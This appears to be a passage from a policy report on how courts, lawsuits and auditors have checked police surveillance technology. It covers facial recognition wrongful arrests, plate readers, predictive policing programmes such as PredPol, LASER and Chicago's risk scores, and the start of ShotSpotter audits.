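UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that *Carpenter* concerned months of records and *Chatrie* only a few hours. That ought to help the Norfolk residents, since the argument against them is that the cameras record too little, but it may not help much. Kagan's reasoning in *Chatrie* was about data that people store with a company, whereas a plate reader photographs a car on a public road. The residents' lawyers also filed their opening brief eleven weeks before the *Chatrie* decision.

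The ruling's practical effect on geofence warrants is smaller than the vote suggests. According to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records*, the justices left lower courts to decide whether the warrant was valid. The trial judge had already admitted the evidence after finding that police had relied on the warrant in good faith. Google had also announced in December 2023 that it would move users' location histories onto their own phones, where a warrant served on Google cannot reach them.

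### Better rules or a licence to expand?

British court rulings seem to have done more to teach police how to write rules that permit more than to constrain them by forcing them to write down limits. No British judgment has reduced the amount of scanning for long, and the Commissioner of the Metropolitan Police called the 2026 ruling an "important victory for public safety". Page expects the ruling to influence the coming legislation in favour of wider use.

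Still, a lawsuit did restrict whom police in London can put on a facial recognition watchlist. Since September 2024, they have not been allowed to list someone for being the victim of a crime or the friend of a suspect. The rule protects the few thousand people who might have been listed, but not the millions who walk past the cameras, which scan everyone regardless of who is on the list. It is harder to tell whether officers obey the rule, and the court is unlikely to find out, since it declined to look into two suspiciously similar watchlists.

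It is also hard to say what police would have done without the lawsuits. Forces had money, working software and ministers' support, so scanning would probably have grown anyway, with looser watchlists. If so, the lawsuits improved the programme without shrinking it. People who object to mass scanning itself have gained very little, and may be worse off, because police can now cite a judgment in response to complaints.

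Narrow claims are part of the reason. Lawyers choose the argument most likely to win, and in Bridges the argument that the rules were too vague had won. A proportionality ruling would constrain police more, because a force can fix vague rules by writing a longer document but can fix disproportionate scanning only by scanning fewer people or finding more wanted ones. Arguing proportionality is risky, since Bridges lost on that point, though the Court of Appeal was judging two deployments in Cardiff at a time when forces had scanned a small fraction of today's numbers.

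*Carpenter* is the strongest evidence that courts can constrain police. Police had routinely collected phone records without a warrant, but for more than eight years they have needed one for the kind of location records at issue in that case. The rule is easy to enforce because phone companies hold the data and have lawyers who can refuse a request made without a warrant. Some agencies got around the rule by buying location data from commercial brokers.

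Police can search a plate-reader database directly, whereas they have to request phone records from a phone company. If the Norfolk residents win, detectives there would have to ask a judge before looking up where a car had been, which would cut searches sharply if they complied. Enforcing the rule would require either software that blocks unapproved searches or someone to check the search logs. In Texas, the state police required agencies to sign an agreement before searching their network, but thousands searched it without one.

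## Wrongful arrests, criminal trials and damages suits

Courts also rule on police software in individual cases, when a defendant disputes the evidence or someone sues over a wrongful arrest. These cases are the best record of how facial recognition searches go wrong, and one of them led to a good rule in Detroit. Elsewhere, police have kept making the same mistakes, often in violation of their own department's policy.

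### From a false match to an arrest

American police departments commonly tell officers that a face recognition match is only an investigative lead. A Washington Post investigation found that officers routinely ignore this and arrest the most likely match without investigating first (cited in Guariglia 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*).

In August 2024, officers in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. An employee of the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had run grainy surveillance stills through the statewide face search system, which returned Dillon, who lives more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a possible match. A restaurant employee then picked his photo out of a line-up, and Jacksonville Beach police used the match and the identification to get a warrant. According to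 the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the police didn't tell the court that a McDonald's employee had called the suspect a "regular", that Dillon said he had never been to the town, or that a plate-reader search had found no trace of his car near the restaurant. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The ACLU represents Dillon, and no court has yet tested his account.

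Someone should refuse to run facial recognition searches on bad photographs. In November 2026 the police inspectorate for England and Wales reported that users of the British system were uploading blurred pictures and pictures with several faces, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. Rules about the software don't solve this. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet requires a minimum accuracy for face matches in every demographic group, but an accurate algorithm can still match a blurred still to the wrong face.

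The software then returns a list of candidates, and the leads-only rule should apply at this point. An officer who follows the rule looks for evidence linking a candidate to the crime that doesn't depend on facial resemblance, such as phone records, a fingerprint or a shop receipt. The British inspectors found that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence and not evidence, and that others knew this but did too little to corroborate the match.

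Many detectives go straight from a face-search match to a photo line-up, which mostly doesn't corroborate the match. A line-up can test a detective's suspicion against a witness's memory when the suspicion rests on something other than looks. But a face search picks a stranger out of millions of photographs because he resembles the offender, and police then place him among filler photos of people who resemble the offender less. Even a witness with a good memory is likely to choose him. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, count at least seven wrongful arrests that came about this way. Ordinary line-up safeguards, such as having the procedure run by an officer who doesn't know who the suspect is, don't help, because the bias comes from the choice of suspect.

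The warrant is the last chance to catch the error before an arrest. A judge has to find probable cause, and a court can invalidate the warrant if an officer deliberately or recklessly left out facts that would have defeated probable cause. But a judge who doesn't know that police used facial recognition has no reason to ask about it. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, even some of the detectives may not have known. A bank's investigator emailed a picture of a fraudster to a list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search and sent back Williams's name. The bank told police in one Maryland county that facial recognition software had identified her, but told police in two others only that somebody had "recognized" her. Detectives compared the photos by eye, thought they looked alike and got warrants without mentioning the software. Williams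 was jailed for six months over withdrawals in a state she had never visited.

In many of these cases, the evidence that should have stopped the arrest was easy to find. Most of the following examples come from Yu and Wessler.

| Person arrested | Police who built the case | Sign that the match was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nijeer Parks, 2019 | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint results, still pending, would have pointed to someone else |
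| Michael Oliver, 2019 | Detroit | He had full tattoo sleeves |
| Porcha Woodruff, 2023 | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Robert Dillon, 2024 | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | No plate reader had recorded his car near the scene |
| Trevis Williams, 2025 | New York City | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

### Counting the known cases

The ACLU had counted 15 wrongful arrests involving face recognition in the United States by June 2026, up from 14 in April. Other counts are lower. The Washington Post had found at least eight by January 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) gave at least nine as of March 2026. Most of the people arrested were Black, and tests have found that many algorithms make more false matches for Black faces.

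Even the ACLU's figure is too low. Its June list of states with known cases omits Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024. Its April list omits Jason Vernau, whom Miami police jailed for three days over a cheque fraud, according to the AI Incident Database. A Jacksonville supermarket manager's case became public later, in September. Adding these three cases brings the total to about 18.

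All these numbers are minimums, because a case is counted only if the arrested person finds out about the software and makes it public. Kimberlee Williams's case was added to the count almost five years after her arrest. The OECD's *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025) attributes the uncertainty to limited disclosure requirements. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that Miami police had run about 2,500 searches over four years, leading to at least 186 arrests, and that only about one in 16 of the people arrested had been told about the technology. If that rate held everywhere, and innocent people were no more likely than guilty people to find out, 18 known cases would imply nearly 300. Innocent people have much more reason to ask, so the true number is probably well below that, but nobody has the records to determine how far below.

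### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, was the first American publicly known to have been jailed because of a false facial recognition match. Someone had stolen watches from a boutique in 2018, and when state police ran a search on a dim surveillance image, his old driving-licence photo came up as the ninth-best match. A security contractor who had watched the video but not witnessed the theft picked him from a photo line-up. In January 2020 officers arrested him at home in front of his family and held him overnight. When detectives showed him the pictures, he answered, "No, this is not me" (Jones 2026, *The Face of Criminality*).

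Williams sued in 2021 with the ACLU's help. Detroit settled in 2024, paying him $300,000 without admitting liability. Under the agreement, officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up, and they may not hold a line-up unless independent evidence already links the suspect to the crime. The department also had to train officers in the technology's risks and audit cases since 2017 in which a face search contributed to an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

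The ban on seeking warrants based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up is better than the leads-only rule because a supervisor can check compliance by reading the warrant request. The request fails if only a resemblance ties the suspect to the crime. Compliance with the leads-only rule is harder to check because it depends on what the detective was thinking.

Detroit police made three of the known wrongful arrests, in July 2019, January 2020 and February 2023. The ACLU lists none there since. At the earlier pace, two or three more would have been likely by mid-2026, and the chance of a gap this long would be less than one in ten. That is decent evidence that something improved, though some cases surface years late. Any improvement can't be credited to the settlement alone, because the department had already tightened its line-up rules in August 2023, after Woodruff sued.

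It is unclear whether Detroit police now use facial recognition less often. Before the settlement, the department ran about 125 searches a year, according to its weekly reports to the city's police board. Neither a total since then nor the results of the audit seem to be public.

The settlement binds only Detroit. Five of the 14 arrests on the ACLU's April list happened after it, two in Florida and one each in Arizona, New York and North Dakota. In the North Dakota case, Fargo police obtained a warrant for Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who then spent six months in jail. Lipps sued in September 2026, alleging that police had treated the facial recognition match as probable cause (McConvey 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

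### Osorio v. Kilmer

Reformers usually ask police to treat a facial recognition match as a lead that cannot establish identity on its own. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, already had this rule, according to Osorio's complaint. Detective Ryan Kilmer nevertheless got a warrant for Osorio's arrest over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank when somebody presented the cheque. He sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution.

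Kilmer denied wrongdoing and claimed qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they broke a constitutional rule that was "clearly established" at the time. The plaintiff must show that the arrest was unlawful and that earlier decisions had made this obvious to a reasonable officer. That can favour police who use new technology, since there may be no earlier decision about the same software.

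On 6 November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. He wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also saw "good reason" to think no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio. This matters because a warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it.

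The ruling establishes that Osorio has a valid claim if his allegations are true. Judges accept the plaintiff's allegations at this stage, so nobody has yet decided what Kilmer did. Kilmer can claim immunity again once both sides have exchanged evidence, and officers can usually appeal a refusal of immunity without waiting for a trial. A trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, and it generally can't "clearly establish" the law for later officers, which would take a ruling from a federal appeals court or the Supreme Court.

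The word "uncorroborated" also leaves a large gap. Dillon's police had a line-up, and Kimberlee Williams's detectives had compared the photographs themselves, so officers in both cases could say they had corroborated the match, however poorly. A court that wanted to prevent most of the known wrongful arrests would have to rule, as Detroit agreed, that another person's judgment that the faces look alike can't corroborate a match.

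Department policies do little for the people they are supposed to protect. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers its members a template under which a proven violation can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. Such a clause can't block a constitutional claim like Osorio's, but it does discourage residents from suing over a breach of the policy.

### Reno and Jacksonville

Police rules about face searches may not apply when a private company runs the search. In September 2023 the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police about a customer, Jason Killinger. Its facial recognition software had matched him to a man the casino had banned months earlier for sleeping on the premises, according to *Complaint*, by his lawyer, Keyser-Cooper (2026). The software had reported a "100 percent match", and Officer Richard Jager arrested Killinger and held him for 12 hours,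 according to Futurism. No police officer had run a search, so a policy on police searches would not have applied, and Jager instead needed training in how little a match proves.

Poor training can also make a city liable for damages. An American city isn't liable for an officer's mistake merely because it employs the officer. The plaintiff must show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train caused the harm. A judge has allowed Killinger to add Reno as a defendant, and Killinger alleges that untrained officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. That number looks high for one city, but the case may force Reno to produce records that would test it. A Reno detective's testimony, described in another item in the AI Incident Database, is more troubling.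 She said that after she concluded that Jager had jailed the wrong man, she was ordered not to write a report.

The Jacksonville sheriff's office made repeated mistakes. It ran the search that led to Dillon, and it arrested a North Carolina man who spent three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. Its deputies also handcuffed the supermarket manager in front of customers and accused him of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl over the internet. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, calls the manager Nick and reports that he lost $45,000 as well as his freedom. A judge ordered the record of his case expunged, but a police report survived. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes such arrests to police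 treating candidate results as probable cause. Repeated mistakes at one agency are stronger evidence of poor training or supervision than a single bad arrest.

### What defendants learn about the software

American prosecutors must give the defence any evidence that favours the defendant and could affect the outcome. Beyond that, disclosure depends mostly on state rules. A prosecutor who doesn't plan to mention a face match at trial can argue that it was only a lead and that the defence has no need to see it. Courts test the reliability of scientific evidence when one side offers it at trial, so the leads-only rule inadvertently keeps face matches from being tested.

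The candidate list from a facial recognition search is often the most useful document for the defence, since it names other people who resemble the offender. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida appeals court refused to order a new trial for Willie Lynch, whom Jacksonville police had identified from a phone photograph of a $50 drug sale. The software had given the match one star for confidence, and Lynch's lawyers never saw the other candidates. The judges reasoned that he hadn't shown the other candidates' pictures would have changed the verdict, although this was very hard to show without seeing them.

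A New Jersey appeals court took the opposite view in *State v. Arteaga* (2023). Francisco Arteaga was charged in the robbery of a phone shop. A search in New Jersey had found no match, so investigators turned to the New York police, whose search produced his name. Witnesses then picked him from photo line-ups. His lawyers asked for details of the software, its error rates, any changes analysts had made to the picture, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. The court ordered disclosure because the information bore directly on whether the identification was reliable.

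The Arteaga ruling is an important precedent, but it binds only New Jersey's courts, and it didn't lead to a public test of the software even in Arteaga's own case. He reportedly took a plea deal after almost four years in jail awaiting trial. Well over 90% of American convictions come from guilty pleas. If a defendant who has been in jail for a year can either plead guilty and go home today or wait eight more months for an expert to examine the algorithm, even an innocent person might reasonably plead guilty. Prosecutors can also drop a case when disclosure might be embarrassing, which helps the defendant but leaves the software unexamined.

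Companies add another obstacle by claiming that their source code, and sometimes their test results, are trade secrets. Police may truthfully say that they don't have the code. Judges can let defence experts inspect the material under a confidentiality order. Much of what the defence needs, including the detective's original picture and the order of the candidates, isn't a trade secret.

Sometimes the defence never learns there is anything to request. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a case can rest on "clean" evidence that police found later, such as a car or a confession, while the software that first led them to the suspect stays hidden.

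While investigating a February 2024 murder, Cleveland police sent convenience store video to a state intelligence group, which searched it with Clearview AI, a facial recognition tool that uses photographs taken from the internet. The software produced the name of Qeyeon Tolbert. Police left the search out of their application for a warrant to search his home, according to the ACLU of Ohio. A detective testified that Tolbert resembled the shooter in his "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", as quoted in Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The trial judge ruled that this fell short of probable cause and threw out the evidence from the search of his home. Prosecutors appealed, and in April 2026 the ACLU and a national association of defence lawyers filed a brief supporting Tolbert.

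Excluding evidence gives police a much stronger reason to be candid than a damages award years later, because they can lose a murder conviction. But exclusion can also free a murderer, and Tolbert may be guilty despite the hidden search.

### The police case for the tool

Police argue that a match is one lead among many, like an anonymous tip, and that detectives have always had to check tips. Known errors are also rare compared with the number of searches. The Federation of American Scientists calls the errors "as much human as machine", and the trade press has also blamed bad protocol.

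This fairly describes the known cases, nearly all of which a phone call or a tape measure could have prevented. The comparison with a tip is weaker, because officers and witnesses tend to trust a computer more than an anonymous caller, and a tip doesn't automatically pick out a person who looks like the offender. The low known error rate means little because so few defendants learn about the search.

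Facial recognition can also clear people. Andrew Conlyn of Florida was charged with vehicular homicide because police believed he had been driving in a fatal crash. He said he had been the passenger. Police body cameras had filmed a stranger who had pulled him from the wreck. Conlyn's lawyers used Clearview AI to identify the man, who confirmed his account, and prosecutors dropped the case in 2022. A correct match early in an investigation may also spare an innocent person whom a witness would otherwise have picked, though such cases go unrecorded. Most defence lawyers can't run these searches, so facial recognition mainly clears people when police choose to use it that way.

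### Payouts and the volume of searches

Damages should deter carelessness if they cost police more than checking would. Clearview's chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on its system. If all 18 or so known victims received as much as Williams did, the total would be $5.4 million, or about $5 a search. The real cost is lower, because many victims have received nothing and police also run searches on other systems. Officers rarely pay any of the damages themselves, because cities usually cover them.

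In Detroit, however, Williams's $300,000 settlement equaled $2,400 for each search in a typical year. A city that runs few searches and has a bad record has good reason to change its rules. A vendor's article, CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), reports that New York's police have run about 26,000 searches with gaps in oversight. One settlement of the same size would add less than $12 to the cost of each search there.

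The money also arrives late. Williams waited more than four years for his. Two years after his arrest, Osorio has only won the right to continue his suit. In the meantime, a department may have replaced its chief, its software and the detective on the case.

Rule changes have mattered more than payouts, but few places have made them. Indiana has put a protection like Detroit's into state law, and a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants. A state law applies to every department, including those that no wrongly arrested person has sued. Enforcing it would still depend on officers telling judges that they had used face recognition software.

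## Audits, independent tests and the decline of predictive policing

People arrested over a false face match can sue, but residents rarely sue over a bad crime forecast because they never learn that it sent a patrol car to their street. Checking forecasting tools therefore falls to auditors and independent testers, who can start work without a victim or a legal claim. Several of the best-known American predictive policing programmes closed between 2017 and 2020. Auditors examined most of them, but the audits caused fewer of the closures than the timing suggests.

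### What an auditor can do

A government auditor can usually demand a police department's records, interview its staff, publish the results and recommend changes, but can seldom order them. The Los Angeles inspector general works for the Police Commission, the civilian board that sets the department's policy and can act on the findings. Chicago's inspector general can only advise the police. The GAO, the federal auditor, reports to Congress, and a federal agency has 180 days to tell Congress what, if anything, it has done about a recommendation.

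Outside testers have no special right to police records. Reporters at The Markup, a technology news site, wanted to know whether forecasts sold to 38 American police departments had come true. They needed to know where officers had patrolled, but only one department shared enough data (*How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software*, 2023).

### Los Angeles: points, zones and boxes

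Los Angeles police started Operation LASER in one district in 2011, with federal money, and had extended it to 16 of their 21 districts by 2018. The program targeted both people and places. Under the original rules, analysts gave people five points each for gang membership, being on parole or probation, an earlier handgun arrest and a violent crime on their record, plus one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years. The 12 people with the most points in each district went on a list of "chronic offenders". Officers could then write to them, knock on their doors or check whether they were following their parole conditions. Analysts also drew zones around clusters of gun crime, and commanders sent patrols there.

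The Los Angeles Police Commission ordered an audit in August 2018, three weeks after a meeting at which the ACLU and a local group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, spoke about the department's use of data. Its Office of the Inspector General published the results in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Reviewers visited eight districts. Five had chosen people on officers' verbal recommendations, and two ignored the points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. Among people whose records broke the points down, 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime.

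The lists may have affected people less than critics feared. Officers who went to check on someone on the lists reported that they could not find the person about 70% of the time, and the reviewers found only one misconduct complaint that clearly arose from a listing. But for about half of the recorded activity, including most of the arrests, the reviewers could not tell whether it was related to LASER.

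The patrol figures were also hard to interpret. Police cars spent 138,498 hours in LASER zones in 2018, but for just over half of those hours the cars were parked and empty. Three districts had drawn a zone that included a police building, so cars in its car park counted as patrols. Violent crime fell by 5% inside the zones and by 4% outside them. The zones did better than their surroundings in seven districts and the same or worse in six.

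The department also used PredPol, a commercial program that marked boxes 500 feet on a side where it expected car theft or theft from cars in the next 12 hours. In January 2019 officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 boxes. Three quarters of the visits lasted less than a minute, and the box with the most visits, 458, contained a police building. Visits that short are unlikely to deter thieves or trouble residents much, so the figures weaken both the department's case for PredPol and the critics' claim that it brought heavier policing to minority neighbourhoods.

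Two computer systems recorded very different totals for the time officers spent in the boxes. For one district, one system showed 9 hours and the other 373. The inspector general declined to say whether either programme had reduced crime. After eight years, the department could not show that the programmes worked, though this is not evidence that they failed.

The department suspended the chronic offender lists in August 2018, as the audit was starting, but the public learned of it only in March 2019. On 9 April 2019, a month after the inspector general reported, commissioners questioned the data programmes at a meeting that drew protesters. Chief Michel Moore and his colleagues ended LASER the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019) reports that a spokesman called the data "inconsistent", which was also the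 inspector general's main finding.

The Los Angeles Police Department kept using PredPol for 13 months after the audit. In October 2019 Moore announced changes to the programme but rejected the charge that it unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods (Los Angeles Times, 2019). He ended it in April 2020, citing the pandemic's effect on the city's budget in a memo that BuzzFeed News obtained. Hamid Khan of the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition credited the campaign against it. The budget explanation is hard to accept, because the inspector general had noted a year earlier that the company provided PredPol to the department free. The company may have started charging, or the related software may have cost money, but it seems more likely that the pandemic gave the department an easy way to abandon something it could no longer defend.

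### Chicago's list of people at risk

From 2012 Chicago police scored people on their risk of becoming the victim or the offender in a shooting over the next 18 months. They scored everyone they had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the arrest was for. By July 2018 a total of 399,412 people had scores, equal to about one in seven of the city's population, though some lived elsewhere. Gunshot victims with no arrest record got no score, because the police had no identity number to attach one to.

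The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) called the department's risk scores unreliable. The police had not updated them between August 2016 and January 2019, so a teenager arrested in 2017 had no score, while someone who had stayed out of trouble since 2013 kept an old one. Arrests counted even when prosecutors dropped the charges. Every sworn officer could see the scores, and some badly misunderstood them. One district commander guessed that 95% of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records confirmed gang membership for 16%.

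Police staff told the inspector general that no outside agency could see the scores, but the county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, the mayor's office sometimes received scores in its morning briefings on shootings, and the police sometimes sent them to prosecutors. Without the power to demand records, the inspector general would have had little reason to doubt the staff's claim.

Independent evaluation came too late to help. The police had hired the RAND Corporation to study the first version of the list. RAND reported in 2016 that people on it were no more or less likely than similar people to be shot, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The department replied that it was already using version five, a response open to any department that changes its model faster than researchers can publish. Nobody evaluated versions two to five.

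Chicago stopped using the scores on 1 November 2019, almost three months before the inspector general reported. The simplest explanation is that the money had run out. The $3.8 million in federal grants that paid for the work ended on 30 September, and the police had made no plan to pay for it themselves. They also did not hold a copy of the algorithm, which belonged to their university partner. The inspector general's review may have had some influence, since it was well under way when the police told the inspector general of their decision in August. The ACLU of Illinois pointed to years of public criticism and a study that found the list ineffective.

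### Plainfield and Santa Cruz

The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) tested forecasts that PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold to the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Plainfield's was the only department that gave the reporters enough patrol data for the test. The reporters compared 23,631 forecasts from 2018 with crimes reported to the police. They counted a forecast as right if a crime of the predicted type happened in the forecast area during the shift, and they enlarged the areas slightly to make a match more likely. Fewer than 100 forecasts were right, a success rate below 0.5%.

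That percentage makes the software look worse than it was. The company issued about 80 forecasts a day, while Plainfield recorded 336 crimes of the relevant types in nearly ten months, or little more than one a day. Even if every crime had fallen in its own forecast box, only about 1.4% of the forecasts would have been right. A fairer measure is the share of crimes that the software predicted, which was 34 of the 336, or 10%. For burglary it was 8 of 116. The Markup judged this slightly better than choosing locations at random, and an officer who knows the town could probably match it.

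Plainfield's police had paid little attention to the predictions. They visited 129 of the predicted locations in the whole period, which officials said was a coincidence. Captain David Guarino thought the $20,500 first-year fee could have gone to the department's mentoring programme for young people. Police had stopped using the software by early 2019, more than four years before anyone published a test of it.

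Santa Cruz, California, where PredPol had its headquarters, passed the first American ban on predictive policing on 23 June 2020. The city's police had stopped using the software in 2017 under a new chief, Andy Mills, who said officers had used it "to do purely enforcement" and that this led to conflict with residents. The ban therefore did not change what officers did, but it could stop a later chief from resuming the practice. A lawyer for the ACLU called it "ironclad" in the Los Angeles Times' *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing* (2020).

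Santa Cruz's *Surveillance Technology Ordinance* (2020) lets the council approve a forecasting tool if it finds that the tool rests on peer-reviewed research, protects civil rights and "will not perpetuate bias". PredPol's chief executive supported the ordinance because he believed that his product already met these conditions, and the company could by then cite a peer-reviewed trial.

New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, in the same ordinance that banned facial recognition. Oakland followed in January 2021, becoming the largest city to ban it, according to the EFF. Pittsburgh suspended its programme in June 2020 because of worries about racial bias and later prohibited such tools.

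### Did the forecasts reduce crime?

PredPol's founders borrowed their model from the study of earthquakes, in which one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. For each box *n* on the map, the model estimates the rate of crime at time *t*:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θ ω e<sup>−ω(t − tᵢ)</sup>

μₙ is the box's usual crime rate, which the software estimates from the past year. The sum runs over every earlier crime in the box, and tᵢ is the time of each one. θ is the average number of further crimes that each crime sets off, and ω is how quickly the effect fades. To use invented numbers, if a box has 0.02 burglaries a day (about seven a year), θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day, then a burglary yesterday adds 0.018 to the rate, nearly doubling it. After a month it adds only 0.001. Each morning the software ranks the boxes by λ and prints the top 20.

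*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared predictive software with human crime analysts in three Los Angeles districts. Each day the software and an analyst each chose 20 boxes on a map for every shift, and a random draw decided which set officers would patrol. Both sets were presented in the same format, so officers didn't know who had chosen their boxes. Over 510 days, patrols guided by the software cut crime by an average of 7.4%, while those guided by the analyst had less than half that effect, too little to distinguish from chance. In separate tests in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime occurred in the software's boxes as in the analysts'.

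The study was carefully designed, but it supports the product less strongly than the headline suggests. If one reduction is statistically significant and another isn't, that doesn't prove the first is larger. Several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, as the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes.

Trials of other forecasting systems were less encouraging. In Shreveport, Louisiana, RAND found no effect in a randomised trial of monthly forecasts built by the police. *Micro Places*, CEBCP's guide to policing research, classes the trial as rigorous, but RAND acknowledged that it may have been too small to detect an effect and that commanders had not carried out the plan consistently.

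Philadelphia ran the most informative test, in 2015 and 2016. Researchers randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups of five. In the first group, commanders told officers about the predicted boxes at the start of the shift. The second group kept a marked car in the boxes, and the third kept an unmarked car there. The fourth had no access to the forecasts. Marked cars cut property crime by 46%, according to *Philadelphia (Pa.) Predictive Policing Experiment (3PE)*, a review on CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's site for rating crime programmes, though other published estimates are nearer 31%. Neither unmarked cars nor telling officers about the boxes affected property crime. Compared with the districts without forecasts, violent crime was 24% higher in those with marked cars and 56% higher in those where officers were only told about the boxes.

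Violent crimes are so rare in a few city blocks over three months that a handful can produce a large percentage change, so the results are not good evidence that forecasts cause violence. CrimeSolutions rated the programme "ineffective" overall but rated patrols of known crime hot spots effective. Visible police in places with a lot of crime seem to reduce it, and software may choose those places somewhat better than an analyst does. Most PredPol visits in Los Angeles lasted under a minute, which made them more like the Philadelphia patrols whose officers had only been told about the boxes than the patrols by dedicated marked cars.

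### What ended the programmes

| Programme | Police stopped using it | Outside review published | Reason police gave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Santa Cruz, PredPol | 2017 | None | Conflict with residents |
| Los Angeles, chronic offender lists | August 2018 | March 2019 | Revising the programme after criticism |
| Plainfield, PredPol | By early 2019 | October 2023 | Officers rarely used it |
| Los Angeles, LASER zones | April 2019 | March 2019 | Inconsistent data |
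| Chicago, risk scores | November 2019 | January 2020 | None in the advisory; the grant had just ended |
| Los Angeles, PredPol | April 2020 | March 2019 | Pandemic budget |

Only LASER's zones closed soon after an auditor reported. Protest had led to the audit, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But campaigners had been objecting for years, and the programme ended within a month of the auditor's findings, which suggests that the audit contributed.

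Smaller departments mostly left because the software did little for them. Milpitas, California, ended a three-year contract after one year. Hagerstown, Maryland, cancelled a $15,000-a-year service in 2018 after a study that the department had commissioned. According to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*, a report by American defence lawyers, the forecasts were skewed because people had reported crimes at the police station and the software treated the station as the scene. In 2020, KQED's *Are California Police Departments Quietly Backing Away from Predictive Policing?* described a general retreat. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023.

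### What replaced them

Los Angeles announced Data-Informed Community-Focused Policing in the same month that it dropped PredPol. *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, written by campaigners and published by the LPE Project, describes it as a new surveillance framework. The department's guidebook, LAPD (2021), still lists "Location-Based Enforcement" as a main part of the approach, along with neighbourhood policing and a focus on victims. Giving up the commercial forecasts and the point scores was a real change, but the department still uses crime data to choose where to send officers.

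Geolitica's customers moved to the patrol platform of SoundThinking, the company that makes the ShotSpotter gunshot detection system. SoundThinking told The Markup that it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, but it already owned HunchLab, the forecasting software from the Philadelphia experiment, which it had bought in 2018. Police departments that lost Geolitica as a supplier could therefore still get crime forecasts from SoundThinking.

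Many departments have since moved to platforms that combine their databases and can, among other functions, rank places and people. These platforms are harder to audit than a product that forecasts crime in 20 boxes on a map each day, because they may not produce a separate forecast to compare with later crimes. An officer may look at a screen and decide where to go.

Britain has moved towards predictive policing as the United States has retreated from it. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that 32 British police forces had used place-based forecasts and 11 had scored individuals. In April the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents on a Ministry of Justice project that used official data on at least 100,000 people to study who might commit murder. The ministry said the project was only research. In August the government offered an initial £4 million for an AI crime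 map, due by 2030, that would combine data from police, councils and social services. A police reform plan in January 2026 included £115 million over three years for AI and automation and a national centre to help forces adopt them. The EU, by contrast, has banned some forecasts of individual offending.

To show whether the British map works as ministers hope, its evaluators will need the records that Los Angeles lacked: which forecasts officers acted on, for how long, and what happened in similar places where they did not act.

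### Gunshot detection in Chicago and New York

Auditors in two cities examined ShotSpotter, reached similar findings and got opposite results.

Chicago's inspector general reported in August 2021 on 50,176 gunshot alerts over 17 months. Officers found evidence of a gun crime after 4,556 of them, or 9%. The others were not all false, but each sent officers into a neighbourhood expecting to meet someone with a gun. In March 2021 a Chicago officer responding to an alert shot and killed Adam Toledo, who was 13. The inspector general also found that some officers had cited the general frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop or search people there, so alerts could affect residents long afterwards.

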